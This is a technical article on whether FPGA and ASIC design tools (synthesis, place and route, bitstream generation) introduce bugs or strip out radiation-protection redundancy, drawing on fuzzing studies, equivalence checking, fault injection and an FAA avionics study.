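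Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in *A Testing Program and Pragma Combination Selection Based Framework* with a method for selecting test programs and combinations of pragmas. Pragmas also make it possible to test a tool without a reference compiler. If two variants of a program differ only in pragmas that should not affect the result, their circuits should produce the same output, so a difference suggests a bug in the tool.

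*HLSTester* (2025) presents a method for checking a particular design. Engineers usually have a test bench for the original C program, but the test bench often uses C features that HLS tools cannot handle. HLSTester uses a large language model to rewrite the test bench, then traces which variables influence the result and compares their values in the C program and in the circuit. A difference may come from the engineer's code or the tool, so the results do not measure how many bugs HLS tools contain. The source hardly matters for a safety-related project, because the circuit is wrong in either case.

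The failure rates from 2021 describe releases more than five years old, so they are weak evidence about current ones. Vendors' lists of known problems give some idea of what remains. In its release notes for version 24.1 of its HLS compiler, Intel (2024) describes a memory interface whose response time can vary. An engineer who uses it must also switch on a signal that makes the circuit wait for the memory. If the engineer forgets, the compiler reports no error, but the Intel program that later joins the finished blocks into a system does.

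### Why place and route is hard to test

Cosgrove and colleagues knew of no earlier work that directly tested whether place-and-route tools are correct. They wrote FUZNET, a fuzzer that generates netlists directly. Generating Verilog with Verismith and synthesising it would have produced only some of the netlists that place and route accepts, and vendors and customers have already tried those most.

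Testing was slow from the start. An average test took about three minutes, three-quarters of it in place and route, so one processor thread could test fewer than 20 netlists an hour. Netlist size therefore mattered. A small netlist gives the tool little to optimise, while the tool wastes time trying to fit one that is too big for the chip.

The correct output is also hard to define, because many layouts of the same netlist are equally correct. The tool changes the logic too, so a tester cannot simply check that the output netlist is identical to the input netlist.

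Vivado's source code is secret, which rules out the common method of steering a fuzzer towards code it has not yet reached. Vivado does log the optimisations it applies, so Cosgrove and colleagues adjusted FUZNET to trigger as many different combinations of these as possible, and found that medium-sized netlists worked best.

### How FUZNET makes and checks a netlist

FUZNET builds a netlist one element at a time from lookup tables, registers, arithmetic blocks and small memories. It can connect a new element to existing wires. It can also create a wire with no source and choose an element to drive it later, which allows loops. Loops are common in real circuits, such as counters, where a register's output passes through an adder and back into the same register. FUZNET avoids loops without a register because their signals may never settle, which would leave the circuit with no definite correct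 output.

After Vivado places and routes the netlist, FUZNET compares the result with the original in up to three steps. It first checks their structure. If both contain the same elements with the same settings and connections, they are equivalent and the test ends.

Otherwise, FUZNET runs an equivalence check much like Verismith's. A SAT solver, which searches for values that make a logical formula true, looks for inputs on which the two netlists differ. If the solver reaches its time limit, FUZNET simulates both netlists with 100,000 random inputs and presumes them equivalent if their outputs always agree. The researchers also ran the simulation as a second check whenever the solver found a difference.

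They tested Vivado 2024.2 with 57,316 netlists:

| Outcome | Netlists |
|---|---|
| Vivado crashed | 288 |
| Vivado rejected the netlist | 1,143 |
| Vivado reached the time limit | 128 |
| Solver proved the two versions equivalent | 3,475 |
| Simulation found no difference | 49,897 |
| Simulator failed | 481 |
| The two versions were not equivalent | 1,904 |

The 1,904 wrong results are 3.3% of all the netlists. As with Verismith, this percentage is not an error rate for real products, and comparing it with Vivado's 2.36% in logic synthesis would not show which step is less reliable.

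The structural comparison never settled a case, because Vivado had changed the structure of every netlist. The solver proved equivalence for only 3,475, so the good result for nearly nine in ten of the netlists that Vivado completed depends on random simulation. Cosgrove and colleagues point out that the solver found every confirmed difference, and that simulation never revealed one after the solver ran out of time. They take this as a sign that solvers find real differences quickly.

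That may be right, but random inputs might also miss errors that are too hard for the solver to find. If an error appeared at only one value of a 32-bit input, 100,000 random values would have about a 1 in 43,000 chance of hitting it. The true number of wrong netlists could therefore be higher than 1,904.

### The two bugs in Vivado

FUZNET isolates bugs by shrinking the failing netlists. The solver's counterexample shows which outputs are wrong, so FUZNET first discards everything that does not feed those outputs, then removes the remaining elements one by one. Unlike with ordinary compilers, the error may vanish during this process although its cause is still there, because Vivado stops optimising once a design meets its speed target, and a smaller netlist meets it more easily. When that happens, FUZNET raises the target clock speed and tries again.

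The researchers isolated two bugs in this way. One involves CFGLUT5, a five-input lookup table whose contents can be changed while the circuit is running. The inputs form an address that selects one of 32 stored bits. In the reduced example, the first input is always 1 and the second is always 0. Vivado replaced both with 0, so the circuit reads from the wrong address. Vivado could have compensated in an ordinary lookup table by rearranging the stored bits, but in this circuit new bits keep arriving from outside and would replace the rearranged ones.

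AMD confirmed the bug and fixed it in Vivado 2025.2. For older releases, it suggested marking the affected parts of the design with the attribute `DONT_TOUCH`, which prevents the tool from optimising them, but this workaround helps only engineers who know about the bug.

The other bug involves CARRY4, a block that computes the carries for four bits of an addition. At each bit, it passes on either the carry from the bit below or a data bit, depending on a control signal. Vivado simplified the block by constant propagation, which removes logic made unnecessary by signals that never change. In doing so, it connected one carry output directly to an input of the circuit, although the two are not always equal. AMD passed the report to its developers but had not confirmed the bug when Cosgrove and colleagues published.

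Both errors arose in the first stage of Vivado's place and route, which optimises the logic before assigning positions. They closely resemble the logic-synthesis bug in which Yosys replaced a shift with a simpler circuit but omitted one condition. But an equivalence check between the RTL and the synthesised netlist would miss them, because Vivado introduces them after synthesis. A project would have to run the check on the netlist produced by place and route, or find the error on the chip. Both bugs occurred even though Vivado had a functional-safety certificate.

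### How far the FUZNET results reach

FUZNET compares two netlists, so it detects wrong changes to the logic but not wrong wiring. If Vivado sent two signals through the same switch on the chip, both netlists could still look correct. FUZNET also leaves out the large memory blocks and dedicated multipliers found on most FPGAs, and it uses only one clock. Many real designs have several clocks, and signals that cross between them often cause problems.

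The results apply only to Vivado. Cosgrove and colleagues also hoped to test Quartus, but Altera encrypts some of its basic elements, which the solver would need to read. Quartus also seems unable to run place and route without first running its own synthesis. The open-source tool nextpnr leaves some connections out of its netlists, and its developers told the researchers that it does not optimise the logic. It therefore cannot make the kind of error FUZNET looks for, although it could still make wiring errors. The researchers left testing VPR, another open-source tool, for later.

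A more basic objection is that synthesis tools might never produce the netlists in which the bugs appeared. Cosgrove and colleagues reply that engineers write or adjust some netlists by hand, that future synthesis tools may produce different ones, and that the same bugs could affect more ordinary netlists. The last point would be the strongest, but they do not show either bug in a netlist from a synthesis tool.

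The objection seems strongest for the CFGLUT5 bug. FUZNET mixes elements from several FPGA families in one netlist, and the bug is in the optimisation that converts them to the chosen chip's family. A design freshly synthesised for that chip should need little conversion, but an old netlist moved to a newer chip would need much more, and long-lived aerospace and nuclear equipment sometimes requires such moves. Almost every design includes additions, so the CARRY4 bug could be more important than the CFGLUT5 bug, even though AMD has not confirmed it.

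### Is the bitstream correct?

After place and route, the vendor's tool encodes the result as a bitstream. An error in this step would put the wrong circuit on the chip even if every netlist were correct. Such errors are difficult to check for because vendors usually do not disclose which bit controls which part of the chip, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of hardware reverse engineering. Cosgrove and colleagues would like to fuzz this step too. They expect it to be tricky, but think any bugs could have a very high impact because engineers trust the step so much.

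Engineers can test the configured chip, but *Bitstream equivalence checking* (Schieber-Knöbl, 2022) notes that extensive testing is expensive. They can instead translate the bitstream back into a readable form and compare it with the design. Most researchers who have done this were worried about sabotage, but the comparison would expose an accidental error just as well.

In *Approaches for FPGA Design Assurance*, Cahill, Hutchings and Goeders (2021) combined programs that turn a bitstream back into a netlist with commercial equivalence checkers. The method detected malicious changes but was slow, because the recovered netlist contains no signal names that the checker could use to match corresponding parts. According to a later paper from the same university, the largest designs had a couple of thousand lookup tables, and some runs took more than 24 hours.

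The later paper, *Assuring Netlist-to-Bitstream Equivalence using Physical Netlist Generation and Structural Comparison* (McKendrick, Faulkner and Goeders, 2023), makes the comparison easier by first rewriting the synthesised netlist into the form it should take on the chip. For example, a two-input AND gate needs a four-bit table, but the Xilinx chips in the study have only 64-bit tables, so the program repeats the four bits sixteen times. It also accounts for swapped inputs, pairs of small tables that Vivado has merged, and tables that merely pass a signal through.

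The two netlists should then match element by element. The program starts from the chip's pins, whose signals are known, and looks for elements with the same type, settings and connections. When an element has only one possible match left, the program pairs the two and uses their wires to help identify their neighbours. The program relies on Vivado for layout information, but errors in that information could only stop the netlists from matching, which could cause a false alarm but not a false pass.

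The researchers confirmed that the bitstream matched the netlist for 42 designs. The largest had 13,164 lookup tables, and the comparison took just under four minutes. They also made 100 changes to each recovered netlist, one at a time, and the program detected every one.

The comparison failed for another 13 designs. McKendrick and colleagues blame the third-party programs used to read the netlists and decode the bitstreams, because those programs do not support every part of the chip. Their explanation is plausible, but it means the evidence covers only designs made from well-documented parts, which do not include dedicated multipliers, for instance. Even if the 42 designs were a random sample, finding no error in them would rule out only failure rates above about 7%. The study is therefore better evidence that the check works than that Vivado's bitstreams are always right.

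Schieber-Knöbl compared the bitstream with the last readable description of the layout, which Vivado can export just before encoding. This comparison checks only the encoding step, and it reliably detected rerouted connections on the same family of Xilinx chips. It would miss an error Vivado made earlier, since the exported description would contain the same error.

A recent open-source project has produced a second bitstream generator for two older chip families. *Silinx* (2026) describes a browser-based design platform for teaching. Its developers feed each finished layout to ISE, Xilinx's older design suite, and require the two bitstreams to be byte-identical. *An Open Implementation Flow for the Xilinx Spartan-3E and Spartan-6* (2026) reports that the bitstreams match for the course examples on all six supported devices and for a range of other designs. To confirm that ISE's layout checks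 would detect a fault, the developers removed all the wiring from one design, and ISE reported 372 errors.

When two separately written programs agree, a random slip in either is unlikely. But the developers treat ISE as the standard, so if ISE encoded some feature wrongly, Silinx would have to reproduce the error to pass its own test.

Companies can also buy a bitstream check. Graf Research's *User-driven verification of FPGA bitstreams* presents PV-Bit, a program that compares a bitstream with the netlist produced by place and route. The company drew on its relationships with FPGA vendors to develop it. *Securing Custom Computing Devices* (Graf, 2025) describes pairing PV-Bit with Questa Equivalent FPGA, which compares the HDL with the same netlist. Together, the two tools cover the whole path from HDL to bitstream, including the wiring that FUZNET cannot check.

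Jonathan Graf, who heads the company, had earlier tried to verify bitstreams by reverse engineering, and he describes an aviation project as a hard lesson. The aircraft's electronics came from several layers of subcontractors, who were bound by agreements to protect one another's designs. PV-Bit is meant to respect such agreements and keep the vendors' formats secret. It would fill a real gap, but Graf is selling it, and he gives no figures for how many bitstreams customers have checked or how many errors they have found.

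## How can a correctly working tool remove a safety feature?

Synthesis preserves the outputs a circuit gives when all its parts work. Many safety features have no effect until a part fails, so an optimiser can remove them as logic that takes up space without changing the outputs.

Radiation is the usual threat in space and, to a lesser extent, in aircraft. A particle can strike a flip-flop and reverse the bit it holds, which engineers call a single-event upset. The strike does no lasting damage to the chip, but the wrong bit stays until the circuit overwrites it. A particle that strikes a gate causes a brief pulse, called a single-event transient, which does harm only if a flip-flop captures it.

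*A Fast Heuristic Algorithm for Redundancy Removal* (2015) calls a gate or connection redundant if removing it leaves the circuit's function unchanged. According to the paper, all commercial synthesis tools remove redundant logic, sometimes several times in one run. They do this because redundant logic makes the chip larger and may slow it down. Redundant logic can also hide manufacturing defects, because no factory test can detect a broken gate that doesn't affect the output.

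### Three registers become one

An engineer who wants to protect the heater cut-off with triple modular redundancy (TMR) might write:

```
always @(posedge clk) begin
  trip_a <= next_trip;
  trip_b <= next_trip;
  trip_c <= next_trip;
end
assign trip = (trip_a & trip_b) | (trip_a & trip_c) | (trip_b & trip_c);
```

The last line computes the majority vote. The signal *next_trip* is 0 on reset, 1 if the reading is above the limit, and otherwise the current result of the vote. If an upset flips one copy, the other two outvote it, and the next clock tick restores the correct value.

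Without upsets, the three registers always hold the same value *t*, so the tool can replace them with one. The vote becomes (*t* AND *t*) OR (*t* AND *t*) OR (*t* AND *t*), which equals *t*, so the tool removes the voter too. This leaves the unprotected cut-off. If an upset changes *trip* from 1 to 0 after the heater has cooled, the power comes back on even though no operator has pressed reset.

Suppose each copy has a 0.0001 chance of an upset between one correction and the next, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic. With TMR, the probability of a wrong output is then

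3 × 0.0001² − 2 × 0.0001³, or about 3 in 100 million.

After the merger it is 1 in 10,000, more than 3,000 times as high.

The calculation assumes, somewhat optimistically, that upsets are independent and that the voter never fails. Wu, Rogenmoser and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing Triple Modular Redundancy for Wide-Link, Low-Latency NoC Routers* that a single particle can flip several neighbouring flip-flops, which is increasingly relevant in modern chips. They therefore required a minimum distance between the copies of each register.

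Regular correction matters as much as the vote. *Strategies for Removing Common Mode Failures From TMR Designs* (2019) points out that a TMR system has a shorter mean time to failure than a single circuit, which is true if nothing repairs the copies. If a single copy lasts a time *T* on average, the first of three fails after *T*/3 on average and one of the remaining two after another *T*/2, so the system fails after 5*T*/6 on average. TMR is still far more reliable than a single circuit over short periods, so frequent correction makes it worthwhile.

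*SYNFI* (2022) documents a merger of this kind in OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. The concern there was attackers who deliberately cause faults, but the effect of optimisation is the same. The signal that starts the erasure of the chip's flash memory had four bits, 1001 for "on" and 0110 for "off", so changing one into the other would take four simultaneous faults. Because the two outer bits are always equal, and so are the two inner ones, the synthesis tool kept two registers instead of four, which reduced the number of faults needed to two.

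During synthesis, the same tool preserved other redundancy on the chip. It kept all three parallel copies of a state machine, and defeating them still took three simultaneous faults. An engineer could hardly have predicted from the source code which protection would survive.

### A recovery branch that looks unreachable

A state machine is a circuit that moves through a fixed set of steps. A heater controller, for example, might clear its memory (000), check the sensor (001), test the power switch (010), load the temperature limit (011) and then monitor the heater (100) until the next reset. Five states need three bits, and three bits give eight codes, so 101, 110 and 111 are unused. A careful engineer adds a default branch that returns the machine to 000 if it enters one of them.

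In normal operation the machine never enters an unused code. The tool can therefore treat the default branch as unreachable and choose whatever behaviour gives the smallest circuit. With the bits numbered s2, s1 and s0 from left to right, the smallest logic for the next state is:

- next s2 = s2 OR (s1 AND s0)
- next s1 = s1 XOR s0, which is 1 when the two bits differ
- next s0 = NOT (s2 OR s0)

| Current code | Next code as written | Next code after optimisation |
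|---|---|---|
| 000 | 001 | 001 |
| 001 | 010 | 010 |
| 010 | 011 | 011 |
| 011 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 101 (unused) | 000 | 110 |
| 110 (unused) | 000 | **110** |
| 111 (unused) | 000 | 100 |

The two versions behave the same in all five states the engineer defined. But if an upset changes the middle bit while the controller is monitoring the heater, 100 becomes 110, and the optimised machine stays there until someone resets it. An upset in the last bit gives 101, which leads to 110 one tick later. Two of the three possible upsets therefore stop the monitoring indefinitely.

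Whether a machine locks up like this is largely luck. If the last state led back to 000 instead of repeating, the smallest logic would happen to take the machine out of any of the three unused codes on the next tick.

Tool makers document this behaviour. Intel tells users of Quartus Prime that a default branch gives no protection if normal operation never reaches it, because synthesis tools remove the logic. Lattice Semiconductor, another FPGA maker, warns that a state machine may never return to a known state once it has entered an invalid one. The ECSS handbook *Techniques for radiation effects mitigation in ASICs and FPGAs* (2016), from European space agencies and companies, calls the default branch necessary but generally insufficient. A renumbered edition replaced the handbook in 2023.

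The choice of state codes also affects whether a circuit can detect an upset. In one-hot coding, each state has its own flip-flop, and exactly one of them is 1. According to the NASA Office of Logic Design, any single upset then produces an invalid code, which a circuit can detect. Some design rules still forbid one-hot coding because the extra flip-flops lead to more upsets. With ordinary binary numbering, an upset can turn one valid code into another. In the controller above, an upset in the first bit changes 100 to 000, and the start-up sequence begins again without any sign of an error.

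### Why an equivalence check can pass both circuits

Equivalence checking compares two descriptions of a circuit for every possible input, but a radiation upset is not an input, and neither description includes an event that flips a register's value. A checker is therefore correct to report that the cut-off with three registers is equivalent to the cut-off with one.

For the state machine, the result depends on the kind of check. A check that starts at reset and follows the circuit from one clock tick to the next never reaches an unused code, so it finds no difference between the two versions. Other checkers match the registers of the two designs and compare the logic between them for every combination of bits. *The Dangers of Living with an X* (Turpin, 2003) describes two commercial checkers that work this way. Such a check would find the difference at 101, unless the engineer or the synthesis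 tool has set it to ignore unused codes. Teams have a reason to use this setting, because without it the checker also reports harmless optimisations as differences.

*Are You Safe Yet* describes using an equivalence checker to compare a design before and after TMR is added, and treats a pass as proof that the TMR was inserted correctly. A pass does prove that adding TMR left the normal function unchanged, but a design would also pass the same comparison if a later tool had removed the TMR.

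### When simulation and synthesis read the same text differently

Protection can also disappear because Verilog has constructs that simulators and synthesis tools interpret differently. A signal can have the value X as well as 0 and 1. Turpin, an engineer at the processor designer ARM, explains that X means "unknown" in simulation, whereas in synthesis it means "don't care", which leaves the tool free to choose 0 or 1. One of Turpin's examples, shortened and with the signals renamed, is:

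```
s = a ? b : 1'bx;
if (s) alarm = 1'b0;
else   alarm = b;
```

The first line sets *s* to *b* when *a* is 1, and to X otherwise. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, the simulator treats the unknown *s* as "not true", takes the "else" branch and switches the alarm on, so a test of the alarm passes. The synthesis tool can give *s* either value when *a* is 0, and the smallest circuit is a plain wire from *b* to *s*. Then *s* is 1 whenever *b* is 1, so the alarm can never switch on.

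By default, the two checkers that Turpin used at ARM accepted this netlist, because a synthesis tool may legitimately replace an X in the source with either value. A stricter setting reveals the problem but can still miss cases in which a register stores an X. Turpin also warns that such an error may go unnoticed until a new version of the synthesis tool replaces the X with a different value. The checkers' defaults may have changed since 2003, but X still has the same two interpretations.

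Designers can create a similar mismatch with hints about case statements, which choose an action based on a signal's value. The hint `full_case` tells the synthesis tool that only the listed values matter, while `parallel_case` tells it that no two entries can apply at once. In their original form, both hints are comments, so the simulator ignores them. Cummings (1999), in *"full_case parallel_case", the Evil Twins of Verilog Synthesis*, calls `parallel_case` "always most dangerous when it works", because the synthesized circuit can then behave differently from the simulated design.

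Cummings demonstrates this with a circuit that switches on one of four outputs, but only while an enable signal is on. The case statement lists the four combinations with the enable on. Adding `full_case` turns the remaining combinations into "don't care", so the tool disconnects the enable input. If the four outputs opened valves and the enable were a safety interlock, one valve or another would always be open. A simulation of the source code would still show all four closed when the enable was off.

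Cummings also reports a large ASIC in which a designer added `parallel_case` to make the circuit smaller and faster. The source code simulated correctly, but the netlist did not work, and simulating the netlist did not reveal the fault. The redesign cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and delayed the product by months. The story is second-hand, from an unnamed consultant, but the mechanism is well established. A proposal published by Accellera (2002), a standards organisation, advises designers to avoid hints that make synthesis differ from simulation, or to use them with great caution. Intel's *Quartus® Prime Standard Edition User Guide* still documents `parallel_case` but recommends against it.

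### Telling the tool what to keep

The most direct remedy is an attribute that stops the tool from optimising a marked part of the design. On OpenTitan, the command `set_dont_touch` restored all four registers of the erase signal, so an attacker again needed four faults. However, engineers have to know what to mark, and the tool gives no error message if they forget an attribute. For example, the signal that enables the chip's debugging functions used the same four-bit code and needed its own `set_dont_touch`.

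Later steps can also undo the protection. Wu and colleagues had to add constraints during physical design, which includes place and route. Some stopped the tool from combining the copies of a register into one larger register with a shared clock and reset. Others stopped it from removing the voters when it optimised across block boundaries.

Many tools offer a "safe" option for state machines, but its meaning varies. Intel explains that the option in Quartus ignores the designer's default branch and sends a machine that enters an illegal state to its reset state. Quartus also removes any signal meant to report the illegal state. An engineer who had written "shut down and raise the alarm" would get a silent restart instead. AMD's *FSM_SAFE_STATE* (2023) describes an option that lets Vivado users choose between several responses. One assigns states codes that differ from each other in at least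 three bits, so the circuit can correct a single wrong bit.

ECSS describes an option in Synplify, a synthesis tool from Synopsys, that does preserve the designer's branch if the source contains one. The handbook still calls the word "safe" misleading, because returning from an illegal state does not undo what the machine did in the meantime, and the option cannot detect a jump between valid states. The added gates are also susceptible to transients. In NASA radiation tests cited in the handbook, TMR and error-correcting codes worked very well at low clock speeds but less well at higher ones, apparently because flip-flops captured more of the transients.

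### Adding the redundancy after synthesis

If synthesis removes redundancy, engineers can add it afterwards. Benites and Kastensmidt (2018) took this approach in *Automated design flow for applying Triple Modular Redundancy (TMR)* because commercial tools tended to remove the extra logic and the constraints that prevented this led to inefficient circuits. Their program inserts the redundant copies into the netlist that synthesis produces.

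Automatic triplication may be incomplete. Wirthlin (2016) shows the log of BL-TMR, a program that triplicates FPGA netlists. The program triplicated 3,431 of a design's 3,451 elements and added 1,931 voters, but it did not triplicate the other 20 elements or any of the external connections. This may be unavoidable, for example where the circuit board provides only one input signal, but a fault in an element or connection that isn't triplicated can affect all three copies of the logic at once.

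Berg (2010), in a presentation on NASA's work with programmable chips, added that this kind of TMR is hard to verify because it does not appear in the RTL, so the engineers' simulations of the source never exercise it. Place and route also still has to run after the TMR is added. The synthesis tool can instead insert the copies itself, in which case it should at least not remove them. Synopsys' *Achieving Functional Safety and High-Reliability Design with Synplify Tool* advertises this feature together with automatic error monitors.

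### Inspecting the netlist

ECSS advises engineers to check the netlist after layout, before they send an ASIC to the factory or program an FPGA. It warns that optimisation can remove TMR or replace radiation-hardened flip-flops with ordinary ones. *Understanding Tool Synthesis Behavior and Safe Finite State Machine Design* (2021) examines how three synthesis tools treat protected state machines by default and reaches the same conclusion.

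Engineers can inspect a few registers by eye, but not thousands. Beltrame (2015), in *Triple Modular Redundancy verification*, automates the search for damaged TMR in a netlist. But Berg and LaBel (2016), in *Verification of Triple Modular Redundancy (TMR) Insertion for Reliable and Trusted Systems*, wrote that no available technique could completely and reliably confirm that TMR had been inserted correctly. They proposed combining existing formal tools with a new search program. Finding three registers is not enough to confirm that the redundancy works, because they may share a clock, a reset signal or the logic that feeds them.

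### Injecting faults

Fault injection tests the protection directly. A simulator runs the netlist, flips one bit at a chosen moment and compares the outputs with those of a normal run. For the cut-off, the engineer would flip each copy of *trip* in turn. If the output changes, the netlist has lost the protection, even if the source code still includes it.

Wu and colleagues used this method on a router, a circuit that passes data between the processors on a chip. They compared an unprotected version with three kinds of TMR, simulating about a million faults per experiment. When they flipped single registers, about 20% of the faults caused an error in the unprotected router and none did in the protected ones. If a tool removed TMR from this circuit completely, roughly 20% of such faults would probably cause an error. Many faults are harmless even without protection, because the circuit never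 uses the wrong bit.

The researchers then injected brief single faults into the netlists produced by place and route:

| Type of TMR | Area, relative to unprotected | Fastest clock (unprotected: 2.6 GHz) | Faults causing an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate routers, vote at the destination | 3.05 times | 2.34 GHz | 0% |
| Three copies of each register, shared logic | 3.64 times | 2.11 GHz | 0.3% |
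| Three copies of registers, logic and voters | 7.04 times | 1.33 GHz | 0% |

The 0.3% arises because a pulse in the shared logic can reach all three registers at once. A tool that merged the three copies of the logic in a fully triplicated design but kept the registers would create the same weakness, and counting the registers would not reveal it. The three separate routers withstood single faults but not an accumulation of them, because nothing corrects a faulty copy. Only full TMR withstood every test. Its area overhead was much smaller relative to a complete block with processors and memory, at 16.8%.

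To detect merged copies, engineers have to inject faults after the step that could merge them. Wu and colleagues flipped the registers in the RTL, where the copies still exist, so that experiment alone could not have revealed a later merger, though the tests on the final netlists could.

Simulation samples the possible faults, while the SYNFI program uses a solver to cover every fault of a specified kind. The researchers used it to find the merged registers on OpenTitan. They also synthesised a protected state machine with Yosys at an aggressive setting, which reduced the number of faults needed to make it skip a state from three to two. Turning off Yosys's state-machine optimisation prevents this. *SCFI* (2022) used SYNFI to test 7,644 single faults in part of another protected state machine, and 32 of them could divert it.

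The number of fault combinations limits this method. Checking 35 million combinations of three faults in OpenTitan's three parallel state machines, a circuit about as large as 356 simple gates, took 38 hours on a 72-core computer. The proof also covered only one state of the circuit. *Fault Proof*, by Traskov, Ehrenberg and colleagues, argues that safety mechanisms suit formal analysis because they are critical and contain relatively few gates. The paper applies formal analysis to a single TMR element and its voter.

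Roland Weigand of the European Space Agency says that radiation-hardened chips very often need special tool settings or hand editing. Engineers check the redundancy formally before manufacture, and may also inject faults into an FPGA prototype. A prototype is much faster than a simulation, but its netlist comes from a separate synthesis run, so TMR that survives in the prototype may still be missing from the ASIC. Tests in a particle accelerator use the real chip, but restoring a missing voter at that stage is expensive.

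## Have tool bugs caused failures in real projects?

No publicly known accident investigation has blamed a bug in synthesis or place and route. Aircraft and equipment makers have reported wrong netlists and faulty layouts in their own work, but without naming the product or the tool release. In the most detailed study of real projects, done for the FAA, Fischler and colleagues found no error caused by a properly used tool. Their study came out in February 2020, the same month as the Verismith results, in which four of the five tested tools produced wrong netlists.

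### Two pilots' displays

Thales Air Traffic Management carried out the FAA study, and the two FPGAs it followed in detail came from the same group. One controls the helmet-mounted display with the misleading connection lines. The other passes video and flight data between an aircraft's systems and a head-worn display for military and airline pilots. Mostly the same engineers designed both, using Altera and Aldec tools. Fischler and colleagues also interviewed engineers elsewhere in the company and eight FPGA designers at scientific institutions, where a faulty chip could ruin an expensive experiment or cause a radiation hazard.

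They attributed some of the errors to the designers alone and others to a confusing interface combined with a designer's inattention. They found no case in which a properly used tool had introduced a fault or failed to detect one.

Besides the bad connections, the first simulation of the helmet controller revealed variables without a defined starting value and signals that the designers had combined wrongly or forgotten to invert. Simulating the netlist then revealed more errors, and the team traced each one to a specific mistake it had made.

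Once the chips were on their circuit boards, the most common cause of trouble was errors in the timing constraints file. Every signal has to reach its flip-flop before the next clock tick. If the file omits a signal or gives the wrong deadline, the place-and-route tool may choose a path that is too slow, and the circuit will fail intermittently. On the second display, the designers had forgotten to constrain some reset lines and secondary clocks.

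Designs with several clocks caused problems in other projects. A flip-flop that samples a signal from another clock domain (the part of a circuit driven by a different clock) may do so just as the signal changes. Its output can then stay briefly between 0 and 1, and two parts of the circuit may read it differently. Each clock domain also needs its own correctly timed reset. Fischler and colleagues recommended a separate review of clocks and resets for every FPGA.

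They rated each kind of error by how likely it is to occur and how serious it would be. These are some of the ratings:

| Error | Main cause | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis produces a wrong netlist | Tool | Very low | Very high |
| Layout does not match the netlist | Tool | Very low | Very high |
| Place and route misapplies the chip's timing rules | Tool | Low | High |
| Place and route has the wrong timing rules for the chip | Tool | Low to medium | High |
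| A connection exists only in the drawing | Designer and interface | Medium to high | High |
| Timing constraints are wrong or missing | Designer | Medium | High |
| Design mishandles several clocks | Designer | Medium to high | High |
| Tests leave out some requirements | Designer | High | Medium |

The likelihoods summarize what engineers remembered. "Very low" means that none of them had encountered the error or heard of anyone who had.

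### Tool errors in other projects

Several cases from the interviews come closer to tool bugs. One designer had received a functionally wrong netlist from a synthesis tool, and traced the error to running the tool on a 32-bit operating system when it was meant for a 64-bit one. Fischler and colleagues mention this as an exception to the engineers' good experience, but still rate the likelihood of a wrong netlist as very low, which contradicts their own definition. The designer had arguably misused the tool, but that makes no difference to the finished product, and a well-designed tool would have refused to run.

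Ready-made blocks had a worse reputation. These are pieces of circuit, such as memory controllers or whole processors, that a vendor supplies for use in many designs. Every engineer warned against relying on them without simulating them first. One vendor's block for moving data in and out of memory had a flaw that took six months to fix. The vendor's first response inspired so little confidence that the designer wrote a replacement block.

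Several engineers had also gotten "significantly incorrect VHDL results" from vendors' tools for setting up state machines. Fischler and colleagues treat these tools as a kind of ready-made block, but one that writes wrong VHDL is hard to distinguish from an HLS tool that writes wrong Verilog. If the study had counted these errors as tool bugs, its conclusion would have been less reassuring.

### Distrust of place and route

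Most of the designers trusted netlist synthesis, but none of them fully trusted place and route. One had seen a timing fault on an oscilloscope, but it was unclear whether the tool had caused it. Nobody could offer a proven case. Fischler and colleagues explain that proof is difficult because when a layout misses a timing requirement, the tool may have made a mistake or the engineer may have given it incomplete constraints. Suspicious incidents were more common with newly released chips, especially at a change of generation.

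Fischler and colleagues concluded that place and route is the riskiest step and the hardest to qualify. Qualifying a tool means showing with formal evidence that it is fit for a stated use. One way is to examine the vendor's development records, but vendors rarely release them, and aerospace is too small a market to persuade them to. The other way is to show a long history of successful use, but chip makers move to a new generation every three or four years, so most of that history involves chips with different rules.

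Netlist synthesis looked more promising, although most experience with it comes from outside aviation. For the most safety-critical aircraft functions, Fischler and colleagues recommended either qualifying the synthesis tool or synthesising the design with two different tools and showing that the netlists are equivalent.

For place and route, they suggested a register of chip versions and tool releases that have proved reliable together. They also proposed qualifying the stable core of a place-and-route tool once and checking only the parts that change with each chip. They acknowledged that the FAA does not normally give tools a special status outside a particular project, which would complicate both ideas.

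In practice, companies avoid the problem by reviewing the tools' output and testing the finished chip. Certification reviewers generally accept this, and Fischler and colleagues suspect this is partly because qualifying the tools is impractical.

### How much two projects can show

If tool bugs caused a noticeable error in a fraction *p* of all projects, the chance that two independent projects would both avoid such an error is (1 − *p*)², which stays above 5% until *p* exceeds about 78%. The two displays alone therefore provide almost no evidence of how common these errors are. They also shared engineers and tools, so they were not independent. The interviews cover many more projects, but Fischler and colleagues do not say how many, and people remember only the tool errors they recognised as such.

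The teams had also not yet shown that their test benches covered every requirement, and on both displays the hardware tests differed from the simulation tests. A synthesis error that affected only an untested case could have survived in either chip. Fischler and colleagues write that none of the developers would regard the absence of known synthesis errors in a few projects as even strong evidence that such errors never happen.

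Their explanation for the good record of synthesis is weaker. They say netlist synthesis has little opportunity to go wrong because it doesn't optimise ambitiously, but later in the same report they note that synthesis tools insert registers and rearrange operations to help place and route. The later description is the accurate one, and the Yosys shift bug that Verismith found arose in this kind of rearrangement.

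They also state that no available tool could test whether two netlists were equivalent, but several companies had been selling equivalence checkers for years. *SHARDELD*, a 2011 study for the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), lists FormalPro, Formality and Conformal. None of the aircraft and equipment makers consulted for that study had mentioned them, so the products were probably little known in aviation. As a result, neither display team had a proof that its netlist matched its source.

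The FAA findings are still compatible with the fuzzing results, partly because engineers write different code from a fuzzer. The display teams also wrote in VHDL, which requires designers to be more explicit about types and widths than Verilog does, and many of the bugs Verismith found involve widths and signs. Both teams used Altera's Quartus for place and route, and one also used it for synthesis. Later releases of Quartus did comparatively well when tested with Verismith.

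The two kinds of evidence have led to very different judgements. Wickerson (2025), in *Towards more reliable EDA tools*, calls the synthesis and checking tools "too buggy" and says that more rigorous engineering could make them more suitable for safety-critical use. Fischler and colleagues regard the tools as reliable in many respects and worry more about the people using them. The engineers' experience is patchy, but it is the more relevant evidence of how often errors occur in ordinary projects. It cannot show that a tool is correct on a design nobody has tried.

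### Errors that aircraft manufacturers reported

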